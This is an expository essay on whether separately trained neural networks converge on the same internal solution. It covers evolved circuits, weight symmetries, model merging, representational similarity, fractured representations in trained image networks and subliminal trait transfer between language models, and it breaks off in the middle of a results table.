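# Do Separately Trained Neural Networks Find the Same Solution? Accident, Brittleness and Convergence in What Training Produces

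## The dispute and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training is an automatic search for numbers that make the program score well on a task, and it leaves open how the program should work inside. People who study trained networks have long disagreed about what kind of solution training tends to find. Some expect an accidental one that happens to work, comes out differently on every run and breaks when conditions change. Others expect a hard task to have only a few good solutions, so that separately trained networks converge on much the same one. If networks do converge, researchers can apply what they learn about the inside of one network to the rest, instead of studying each from scratch.

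### A circuit that nobody designed

The expectation of accident has a precedent in electronics. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) let a blind search configure a real chip, a field-programmable gate array. This kind of chip is a grid of identical cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, and a string of 1,800 bits set what each cell computed and which neighbours it took input from.

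The circuit had to tell two tones apart. Its input was a square wave at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and its output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. This would be trivial with a clock, but the circuit had no clock and no outside components. Each cell passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude shorter than the periods of the waves the circuit had to time. Many people thought such a circuit couldn't work.

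Thompson's search used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. He started with 50 random bit strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of high-ranking parents, often spliced from two of them, with two or three random bit flips each. At the start, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. From about generation 4100 the behaviour looked perfect, and Thompson stopped at generation 5000, after two to three weeks.

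He then worked out which cells mattered. A program repeatedly picked a cell at random, froze its output at a constant value, and left it frozen if the circuit still scored as well, until it could freeze no more. Near one corner the losses were too small for the program to detect, so Thompson finished the job by watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. Thirty-two cells remained unfrozen. Several of them had no chain of connections leading to the output, but freezing them made the circuit worse. In one case, freezing the cell's function crippled the circuit, although that function fed no other cell. Thompson guessed that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, side effects that digital designers try to prevent.

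The result depended on the conditions of the search, though less than one might expect. During evolution the chip's case was at about 31 °C, give or take five degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. He also loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip, though he did not try a second chip. In the new region the former best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect behaviour. To remedy the dependence on conditions, he proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures.

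### Networks, seeds and gradient descent

A neural network has *weights* where Thompson's circuit had its bit string. The network takes in a list of numbers, say the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of *layers*. A typical layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a simple fixed function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero:

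h = max(0, Wx + b)

Here x is the layer's input list, h is its output list, and the table W and the list b hold its weights. Each entry of h is the activity of one *neuron*, and the whole list is the layer's *representation* of that input. The *architecture* is the network's wiring plan, which the designer fixes before training. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A recurrent network works through a sequence step by step and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. In a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, each position in a text can draw directly on information from other positions.

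The designer does not fill in the weights. 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay by a pseudonymous writer on AI, describes training bluntly: create giant blocks of random numbers, then adjust them bit by bit. The adjusting goes by the name of *gradient descent*. One writes down a loss L(w), a number that measures how badly the network with weights w does on the training examples. Calculus gives the gradient ∇L(w), which tells for every weight how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Then one moves all the weights a small step downhill,

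w ← w − η∇L(w),

where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this a great many times. In practice each step uses only a small random sample of the examples (hence "stochastic" gradient descent). The random choices come from a generator that starts from a single number, the *seed*. Change the seed and the run starts from other weights and usually meets the examples in another order.

Specialists in optimisation often reserve "black-box" for methods that use no information about a system except its score. Thompson's search was black-box in that sense, but gradient descent isn't, because it uses the network's exact formula. In a wider sense that covers both, a search is black-box if it changes a system to improve a score while nobody specifies or inspects how the system works inside. The gradient gives the direction in which to change a weight but no information about what the weight is for,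 and a loss that depends only on outputs has the same value for any two mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

The two searches still differ. A genetic algorithm gets one number from each trial and has to find improvements by guessing. Thompson's run needed roughly 250,000 trials (50 strings times 5,000 generations) to set 1,800 bits. Gradient descent gets a slope for every weight from one calculation, which makes a search over billions of weights practical, but it needs a loss with slopes to follow. Thompson's search needed something similar. Earlier attempts that scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold failed, because small improvements did not raise the score.

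The two also differ in what they can exploit. A trained network is a file of numbers with no stray coupling between neighbouring cells to exploit, so copying it to another machine in a colder room causes no comparable upset. It can, however, exploit any regularity in its training data, including regularities that don't hold anywhere else.

### Contingent, brittle, messy

Thompson's circuit attracts three complaints at once, and arguments about neural networks tend to run them together. They come apart easily.

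A solution is *contingent* if it depends on accidents of the search, such as the seed, the architecture or the order of the data, so that another run would have produced a different one. It is *convergent* if separate runs or different architectures reach the same solution, at some stated level of description. For example, the polarity of the circuit's output in Thompson's run was contingent. At generation 1400 the output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 2800 it was low for that tone and high for the other. The score used the absolute size of the gap between the two outputs, so the flip was not penalized. The final polarity was a matter of luck, and it made the circuit neither more fragile nor harder to describe. Thompson was glad to allow both polarities, reasoning that a task with more solutions is easier to solve. It is hard to say how much else would have differed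 in a second run, since his paper follows one successful run in detail.

A solution is *brittle* if it fails under small or unfamiliar changes to the input or the setting. One example is the straight line that best fits a few points from one arm of a parabola. Everyone who computes it by least squares gets the same line, and two numbers describe it completely, but it is badly wrong far enough beyond the points. Trained networks can fail in a similar way. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) discuss FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million weights, trained on 200 million photographs of 8 million people. They write that the same network, trained without East Asian faces, will show the "other-race effect", the drop in accuracy that people show for faces unlike those they grew up with. The weakness comes from a difference between training inputs and later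 ones, called a *distribution shift*, so anyone who trains on the reduced set should expect it, whichever seed they use.

A solution is *messy* if it resists compact description, because one function is spread over many parts or one part mixes many functions. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. One neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could find no subtle property that these share. Such neurons are *polysemantic*. Elsewhere in the network, one layer has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car signal across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They explain this by *superposition*, in which a layer has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it packs several into each. Later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear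 in the same picture, so the mixing does little harm on ordinary photographs. The mixing also need not be an accident. If a shortage of neurons causes it, every training run should show some, even if the random seed determines which things share a neuron.

### What counts as the same solution

Whether two networks have found "the same solution" depends on what one compares.

The strictest comparison is of weights, and those of separately trained networks almost never match, because the neurons in a layer can be reordered, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer of 512 neurons allows 512! such orderings, a number with more than a thousand digits. Two runs could therefore agree in everything that matters and still have weights that look unrelated.

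One can compare the geometry of representations instead. Yao and Feucht (2024), in *Universality*, a set of course notes, separate two claims that sound alike: that networks arrive at the same vectors, and that they arrive at the same similarities between vectors. Write f(x) for the list of activities that input x produces in a layer. The similarity of two inputs is then the inner product

K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩.

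Rotating all the vectors together changes every f(x) but leaves K unchanged, so two networks can agree completely on which inputs are alike without having any neuron in common. *Representational similarity* scores measure this agreement. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise relations among a set of inputs at once. The mutual nearest-neighbour score lists the k inputs closest to a given input in each network, then reports the share that the two lists have in common, averaged over inputs. Papers often call this agreement "alignment", a usage unrelated to human aims. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging towards one shared statistical model of reality, is a claim about geometry in this sense.

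Researchers can make a finer-grained comparison using *features*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as curvature at a given angle. Networks often represent a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Where superposition hides the features, researchers often train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and then compare the dictionaries.

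Features take part in computations, so we can also ask whether two networks carry out the same *algorithm*. Two programs might contain the same two-digit numbers and add them correctly but use different algorithms, with one carrying digits and the other looking up the answer in a table. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together perform an identifiable computation.

The last way to compare networks is by behaviour, meaning their outputs. Agreement on familiar inputs is weak evidence of a common solution, because any two networks that do the task well must largely agree on them. Agreement on unfamiliar inputs, including shared mistakes, is much better evidence. Networks with the same architecture and identical weights must match in every other respect, but matching outputs guarantee very little about weights or internals. This leaves room for the fractured entangled representation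 hypothesis, which is roughly that a network can give the right outputs from disordered internals.

### Inscrutable matrices

Much of the recent argument goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "giant inscrutable matrices." Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is perhaps the best-known pessimist about advanced AI, complains that nobody knows what goes on inside these matrices of floating-point numbers. He thinks the networks are a mess, but he doesn't claim that nothing better exists. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect catastrophe, grants that there are simple, robust solutions that work, but says we don't have the textbook from the future that describes them.

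In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked what exactly the complaint was. An intelligent system has to store facts somewhere, such as that tyres are usually black. If programmers typed in all these facts, the source code would be too long to read. If a learning algorithm picks them up instead, that algorithm may be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3. Replacing GPT-3's matrices with a diagram of 175 billion unlabelled arrows wouldn't help either.

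One commenter answered with a rule from engineering, that in any field people get secure artefacts by restricting how they build them, rather than by generating something with arbitrary methods and trying to secure it afterwards. It can be easy to prove things about a program written in a disciplined style, and close to hopeless for an arbitrary binary off the internet. Thompson describes conventional circuit design similarly. Designers break the system into parts that a person can understand separately, limit how the parts interact, and repeat this at each level. He deliberately dropped those restrictions to see how much efficiency designers had been losing to them. I think the rule is sound, but it supports only a conclusion about proof.

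 An artefact can defy verification and still come out the same on every run.

Hasson and colleagues, who are neuroscientists, reach a similar view from biology. They argue that evolution and training are both blind fitting processes, and that people wrongly read elegant design principles into the products of both. A network trained this way doesn't learn the rule that generates its data. It is trained on so many examples that nearly every new case falls between old ones, where it can interpolate. This position agrees with the pessimists that training produces a mess, but suggests that the result is less contingent than they think. Hasson and colleagues warn against treating the structure of FaceNet's final layer as a property of the network, because with dense enough data that structure mostly reflects the faces in the world. If so, two systems fitted blindly to the same world should have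 a good deal in common.

1a3orn takes the argument about the world further. Image networks build up from lines and curves to eyes and faces because images are structured that way, and text covers anything that exists, might exist or couldn't exist. So any model that predicted all human text as well as GPT-4 does would be about as hard to interpret, whatever it was built from. Matrices may even be the easiest to study, since brains and analogue devices are harder to measure. 1a3orn also lists cases where researchers made progress, including small networks whose algorithms they worked out in full and a language model they edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

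This is a persuasive account of why large models are complicated, since a system that predicts a rich domain well has to get the information from somewhere. But it doesn't explain all the mess. Thompson's task had two possible inputs and a one-bit answer, and the circuit was still baffling. 1a3orn could fairly reply that the medium was analogue, which is the kind the essay calls hard to read. The car detector in InceptionV1 is harder to explain this way, because the network had a clean signal for cars and then blended it with dogs, although the two aren't blended in the world. If superposition is the right explanation, that part of the mess comes from a shortage of neurons. Several people in the 2025 discussion also objected that they had never hoped to read all of a system's knowledge, only the part that makes decisions, and that in a language model the two are mixed together, which the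 complexity of the domain doesn't explain.

The argument also does not show that separately trained networks reach the same solution. Even if any good model of text will be complicated, each could be complicated in its own way. Two encyclopaedias, for example, can hold the same facts, one arranged alphabetically and the other by theme, and a reader who has learned to find things in the first will not know where to look in the second.

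### What Legg's theorem proves

Another commenter in that discussion argued that inscrutability was inevitable, citing a mathematical proof in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006). The commenter took the proof to show that a computable learner can predict complex sequences only if it is as complex as they are, and concluded that AI systems must get harder to understand as they get better.

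Shane Legg's setting is this. A sequence ω is an endless string of 0s and 1s that some program can generate, and its Kolmogorov complexity K(ω) is the length of the shortest such program. A predictor p is a program that takes the sequence so far and outputs a guess at the next symbol. It *learns* ω if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. The theorem says that if p learns every sequence of complexity at most n, then

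K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p.

To prove this, suppose a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and consider the sequence whose next term is always the opposite of p's guess. Since p is wrong at every step, this sequence must have complexity above n. But a program can generate it by running p and flipping the answer, which adds only a few lines to p, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. The complexity of p must therefore also be above n, up to a constant.

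The result depends on the word "every". The commenter's reading is false for single sequences. In a counterexample from Legg's paper, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 0s, however complex its beginning. A later lemma shows that one fixed, short predictor learns all the sequences for which some program, at least from some point on, produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The predictor runs every program of length up to n for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that matches the data so far. The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are therefore practically impossible to compute, which makes them a strange model for text that people have written.

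The commenter's side has some support, because that short predictor is useless in practice. It could need around 2²⁰² steps to predict the hundredth symbol. Legg also points out that the theorem still holds if the measure of complexity takes running time into account. So a predictor that is both fast and good on rich data may well have to contain a great deal. That is plausible, but it needs a separate argument, because the theorem still concerns predictors that succeed on every sequence up to some bound, and no trained network is known to do that. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) state their negative results in similarly general terms, as ruling out a practical algorithm that could learn any computable data.

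The theorem is also about the length of the learner, which Legg calls p, and that length doesn't include anything p works out from the sequence as it goes along. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of p is the training code, which is short, but the commenter was talking about the learned weights. A long predictor also isn't necessarily tangled, since Legg shows that one close to the minimum size can consist of a simple procedure plus one enormous whole number. None of this shows whether two predictors of the same data would resemble each other.

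### The claim that features are universal

That requires a claim about recurrence, which Olah and colleagues made in 2020. They proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called the last claim *universality*. They made all three claims as deliberate speculation, and compared them to the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

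Their evidence came from vision models. Curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle, appeared in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They also found a less predictable kind of neuron, which responds to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other and helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Both kinds appeared in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). Some low-level features also recurred in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual collection of objects.

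Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal", and it covers a couple of simple features from early layers, where the case for convergence was already strongest. Researchers widely accepted that the first layer of a vision network learns much the same edge filters each time it is trained. A 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series that continues this line of work, reports that heavy superposition made analogous structure much harder to find in language models, and it takes most of its examples from vision.

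Others have since stated the conclusion with far less caution. *JDP Reviews IABIED*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accuses MIRI's circle of staking everything on "a vast space of minds that doesn't actually exist in practice", and cites the growing evidence for convergent representations. That evidence is about how networks represent their inputs. A claim about minds needs a further premise, such as the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which extends the idea of convergence to the concepts that different learners form.

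Even for vision, Olah and colleagues had not yet met their own standard of proof for universality. Two neurons in different networks can have correlated activations and still detect different things. For example, a fur detector and a dog detector will respond similarly to most photographs. Olah and colleagues wrote that establishing universality would require characterising a feature properly in several networks, finding its counterparts over several layers, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network.

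## How one function can have many internal forms

Reordering a layer's neurons is one way to change a network's weights without changing what it computes, and there are others. Two *hidden units* (neurons between input and output) are enough to show how this works. Take a network with one input x and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, 2x + 1),  h₂ = max(0, −x + 4),  y = 3h₁ − 2h₂

At x = 2 the hidden layer holds (5, 2), and the output is 15 − 4 = 11. If we swap the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the hidden layer becomes (2, 5) and the output is −4 + 15, which is still 11. The output is unchanged for every other x too, because the order in which we add the terms doesn't affect the sum.

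Rescaling also changes the weights without changing the function. We can multiply everything that goes into the first unit by 10, so that h₁ = max(0, 20x + 10), and divide its outgoing weight by 10, from 3 to 0.3. At x = 2 the unit's activity is now 50, but it still contributes 15 to the output. This works for any positive factor c, because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z). Engineers call this type of unit a ReLU, for rectified linear unit.

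Written as a list, the original weights are (2, 1, −1, 4, 3, −2). The swap changes them to (−1, 4, 2, 1, −2, 3). Rescaling the original weights instead gives (20, 10, −1, 4, 0.3, −2).

A realistic network has far more such lists. Small Transformers commonly have layers of 3,072 units, and the number of ways to order the units in one layer has about 9,400 digits. In a model with twelve such layers, each can be reordered independently, so the total number of orderings has more than 112,000 digits. Rescaling adds a continuous choice for every ReLU.

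If some combination of swaps and rescalings turns one network exactly into the other, their weights differ only by relabelling, and the two networks agree on every possible input. But relabelling can still change a measurement, because rescaling alters the similarities between inputs, although swapping doesn't. In the original network, the inputs 2 and 0 produce the hidden vectors (5, 2) and (1, 4), whose cosine similarity (the inner product divided by both lengths) is 0.59. After the rescaling, the vectors are (50, 2) and (10, 4), and their cosine similarity is 0.94. By this measure the two inputs are now nearly alike in the hidden layer, though the network still computes the same function.

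Transformers have more of this freedom. Li and Shen (2026) describe the main kinds in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. Every layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*. One can rotate that whole list without changing the output, as long as every layer's weights are adjusted to compensate. Attention heads, which select the other positions in the text to draw on, can swap places like hidden units. Inside a head, the attention score depends on the product of two weight matrices, so one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the second.

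### Averaging two networks

Averaging two networks is one way to find out what remains after relabelling. Averaging the toy network with its swapped copy turns both units into max(0, 0.5x + 2.5), each with an outgoing weight of 0.5. At x = 2 the average gives 3.5, although the original and the swapped copy both give 11. Undoing the swap before averaging gives the original network.

To compare separately trained networks A and B, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between their weights, θ(λ) = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B, with λ running from 0 to 1. The *loss barrier* is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of its two ends. When it is close to zero, the networks are *linearly mode connected*. Many researchers take this to mean that the two networks lie in the same basin of the loss landscape, as *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) recounts. The idea began with two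 papers from 2018, which found that a path between two trained solutions can usually avoid a large drop in performance if it is allowed to bend. In 2022 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that a straight path would usually work too, once the units of one network were suitably reordered.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gave three methods of finding that order. The first pairs units whose activities agree on the same inputs, the second pairs units whose weights agree, and the third searches for the order that gives the halfway network a low loss. According to *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), such matching nearly removes the barrier between separately trained ResNets, a type of convolutional network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection. It works better in wide networks and worse in deep ones.

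Researchers took longer to find a way to match separately trained transformers. Li and Shen tested Vision Transformers, which sort photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. Between two mid-sized ones (ViT-Base), the barrier was 6.57, and matching by weights only lowered it to 6.50, even though the method allowed for rotations and swapped heads. Guessing evenly among a thousand categories gives a loss of about 6.9, so the averaged networks were close to useless.

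*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) had already tried learning the match instead, by adjusting the relabelling step by step so that the networks along the line score well. In Li and Shen's comparison, this method cut the barrier to 2.00. They reached 0.82 by relabelling both networks at once and using more of the freedom inside each head. For Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 160 million weights, the barrier fell from 6.28 to 0.18. The largest Vision Transformer stayed above 69% accuracy along the whole line. Barriers also stayed low for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights, but were much higher for OLMo-7B, another open language model of about that size.

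The relabelling leaves each parent's function intact, so these networks were much closer together than their raw weights suggested. It is harder to say how much closer, because the procedure searches an enormous set of equivalent forms for a pair that averages well, and a good average doesn't prove that each unit does the same job as its partner. Comparisons within the Pythia family have another problem. EleutherAI released extra Pythia models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that they had all started from the same weights. Any study that treats them as independent will overstate the agreement. The vision results don't have that problem, and their barrier shrank by nearly 90%. The remaining barrier may come from relabellings that the method missed, or from real differences.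 Li and Shen suspect that data, starting weights and the course of training all contribute to the poor OLMo result.

### An elephant in the hidden layer

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows exactly how much the hidden layer of a network simple enough to solve by hand can vary while the function stays fixed. The network has two layers and no max operation, so the hidden layer holds W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x.

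The smallest case has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and its task is to multiply by 6. The weights (1, 6), (2, 3) and (100, 0.06) all do this. With more units the weights become matrices, but the same freedom remains, because W₂ can undo whatever W₁ does to the data as long as W₁ preserves the information the task needs. Braun and colleagues sort the perfect solutions into four nested or overlapping kinds, according to which other quantities they keep small. In the table, X holds all the training inputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries.

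| Kind of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Similarities between inputs in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | The overall map, ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activity and output weights, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | All weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

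Braun and colleagues use a small family tree of items as their example task. The network receives each item as a random vector and must output which branches of the tree the item belongs to. Among the general solutions, they picked one whose hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points, yet whose outputs are still exactly right. The similarities between items in this solution have plenty of structure, but none of it comes from the tree.

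The elephant is impossible under either of the stricter conditions. A network that minimises its representation norm must place items close together when they are close in the tree. Minimising the weight norm instead gives a mixture of the tree and chance resemblances between the random input vectors. In both cases, one can still rotate the hidden layer, so single units can look arbitrary, but the similarities between items are the same in all solutions that meet the same condition.

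Would anything push a real network towards the stricter kinds? Braun and colleagues checked three candidates. Noise in the inputs doesn't do it, because the damage depends only on the product W₂W₁, and that says nothing about how the two layers share the work. Good performance on new data doesn't either, for much the same reason. Noise in the weights does. In the multiply-by-6 network, adding independent noise of variance σ² to each weight causes an expected squared error of

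(w₁² + w₂²)σ² + σ⁴

for an input of 1. The main term is about 10,000σ² for the weights (100, 0.06) and 13σ² for (2, 3), and it is smallest, at 12σ², when both weights equal √6. In the full linear network, the solutions that best tolerate weight noise are exactly the minimum representation-norm ones, provided one scales the noise in each layer suitably. A penalty on large weights, which is common in practice, pushes in a similar direction.

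Networks that use max operations, such as ReLU networks, can also compute the same function in many internal forms. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to read handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activity until the responses to 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label. They also made changes that leave the function exactly intact, such as adding units with no outgoing effect, or duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. These changes didn't raise the error on new digits, but the altered networks got worse faster than the originals when noise was added to their weights.

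This result shows which solutions exist, not which ones gradient descent finds. Producing the elephants took a deliberate second round of optimisation. Braun and colleagues started from a digit network trained in the ordinary way from small random weights, and its hidden layer reflected the ten digits quite clearly.

### The skull

In the next case, the disorder arose without anyone forcing it. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks that each produce a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the image. One can also plot any hidden neuron's activity across the same canvas, which makes the whole computation visible. The neurons use a mixture of simple functions, some of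 which are convenient for pictures. For example, a sine produces repeating stripes, and a bell curve centred on the middle of the canvas produces left-right symmetry.

The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. It showed 15 images, and the visitor picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then produced the next batch by altering the networks' weights and occasionally adding a neuron or a connection. Visitors could publish pictures they liked, and others could breed from those. People had no target and picked whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

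Kumar and colleagues tried to reproduce the skull image by training a network with gradient descent. Training got stuck in all three attempts that used the evolved network's irregular wiring. So they rewrote that network as a regular stack of layers that performs the same computation, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the evolved skull at every pixel of a 256 by 256 image. The resulting image looks the same as the original.

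The neuron pictures differ, however. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and the remaining neurons pass earlier ones along. In the trained copy, only the output layer is symmetric. The twelve layers below it contain a patchwork of fine-grained patterns that look nothing like a skull.

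They then gradually changed single weights and watched how the picture changed. Some weights in the evolved network open the mouth, and one makes the skull wink. Changing weights in the copy distorts the picture meaninglessly and almost always breaks the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, but they also released the full set. A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple swings the stem from side to side, while a weight that changes the fruit's size in the trained apple also disturbs the stem.

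They call the copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is *fractured* because the network handles one idea with several disconnected mechanisms, here one for each side of the face. It is *entangled* because things that should vary separately affect each other, as when the colour of the apple's stem changes with the background. They hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce both faults, and that large language models may contain many of them.

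Any rotation of a layer describes it equally well, so the copy might have an order that doesn't show when it is viewed neuron by neuron. Kumar and colleagues tried rotating the layers with principal component analysis, which lines the axes up with the directions of greatest variation, and the pictures became slightly more orderly. The researchers also moved weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The evolved skull still changed sensibly, while the copy still lost its shape. Training a plain ReLU network also produced a mess.

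So the disorder is real, but it may reflect the task more than gradient descent. The copy was trained on every pixel it had to produce. It never had to draw another skull, and nothing in its loss rewarded using shared machinery for the two halves. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen with two skulls, or eight, or trillions, and leave the question to future work.

Human selection also helped the evolved network a great deal. People like symmetry, and visitors selected for it somewhere between steps 20 and 36 of the lineage, long before the picture showed a face. They also bred only from pictures whose altered offspring were worth keeping, which favours networks that tolerate random changes to their weights. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, pressure to tolerate weight noise ties a hidden layer to its task. Extending that result to Picbreeder is a stretch, but the same pressure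 could explain much of the skull network's orderly structure without open-endedness.

Gradient descent may not be what makes the trained network messy. In a 2011 experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, Woolley and Stanley gave the evolutionary algorithm NEAT the Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no visitors to guide it, and the resulting networks had far more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target causes the messiness. The skull experiment also compares an evolved network with a trained one, so it doesn't show whether two networks trained from different seeds would differ. They could be messy in much the same way.

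For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on odd behaviour as evidence. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. A 2025 version of GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. These examples fit the hypothesis, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the model has seen too few apes with extra thumbs, and Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-4 no longer makes the counting mistake. They reply that better coverage could hide a fracture without fixing it, as it does in the skull. That is a fair reply, but it means behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right.

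### Lessons that only a twin can learn

A network's accidental internal form can still have consequences, and the best evidence comes from one language model teaching another. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then train a "student", which is the same model without the cat instructions, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" much more often than it did before training.

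Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same result for a skill. A teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student built on the same model trained on those answers and got better at counting letters. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control student whose teacher had no special skill.

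Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. Roughly, if student and teacher begin from the same weights, then training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in the teacher's direction, even when those outputs have nothing to do with the trait. The reason is easiest to see in a single training step, the case with which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) begins. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let δ be the small change to them that gave the teacher its trait. Write J for the table of slopes that tells how the output on some input x responds to each weight at θ₀. The teacher's output on x then differs from the untouched model's by about Jδ. A student at θ₀ that takes one gradient step to shrink this gap moves its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is

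δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever x is. It moves at least partly in the same direction unless that change had no effect on the teacher's answer to x.

The argument only works if the teacher and student have the same J. A student with different starting weights has different slopes, and its step may overlap with δ positively, negatively or hardly at all. Shuffling the student's hidden units before training wouldn't cause this, because gradient descent would make the same changes in the shuffled positions and the student would pick up the trait just as well. A failure of transfer therefore points to differences between the networks that remain after their units are matched up. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that some accidental structure in the teacher turns a preference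 for cats into a slight bias in the numbers it generates. The student needs the same structure to turn that bias back into a preference for cats, and training on similar data doesn't necessarily produce it.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that traced most of the transfer to a few positions in the number lists, where teachers with different traits would have predicted different next tokens (the word pieces or digits that a model writes one at a time). Nief and colleagues found that the transfer is also fragile. They used LoRA, a form of training that needs less compute because it freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The effect depended heavily on the size of the correction, called its *rank*. In one Qwen model, the share of answers that named a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 10.3% at rank 512. Ordinary training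 of all the weights produced no effect, so they concluded that LoRA causes it. Tang and colleagues disagree, because they did get transfer in Pythia-160M by training all the weights with plain gradient descent.

Tang and colleagues also tested how much a shared starting point matters. They paired small language models that had the same starting weights, the same pretraining data, both, or neither. The same data meant the same order of texts for Pythia and the same collection of texts for OLMo. For each pairing, they trained many students on number lists and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The table gives the median gain among those students in the probability of the animal's name, in percentage points.

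| What teacher and student share | Pythia-160M: students above all controls | Gain | OLMo-1B: students above all controls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

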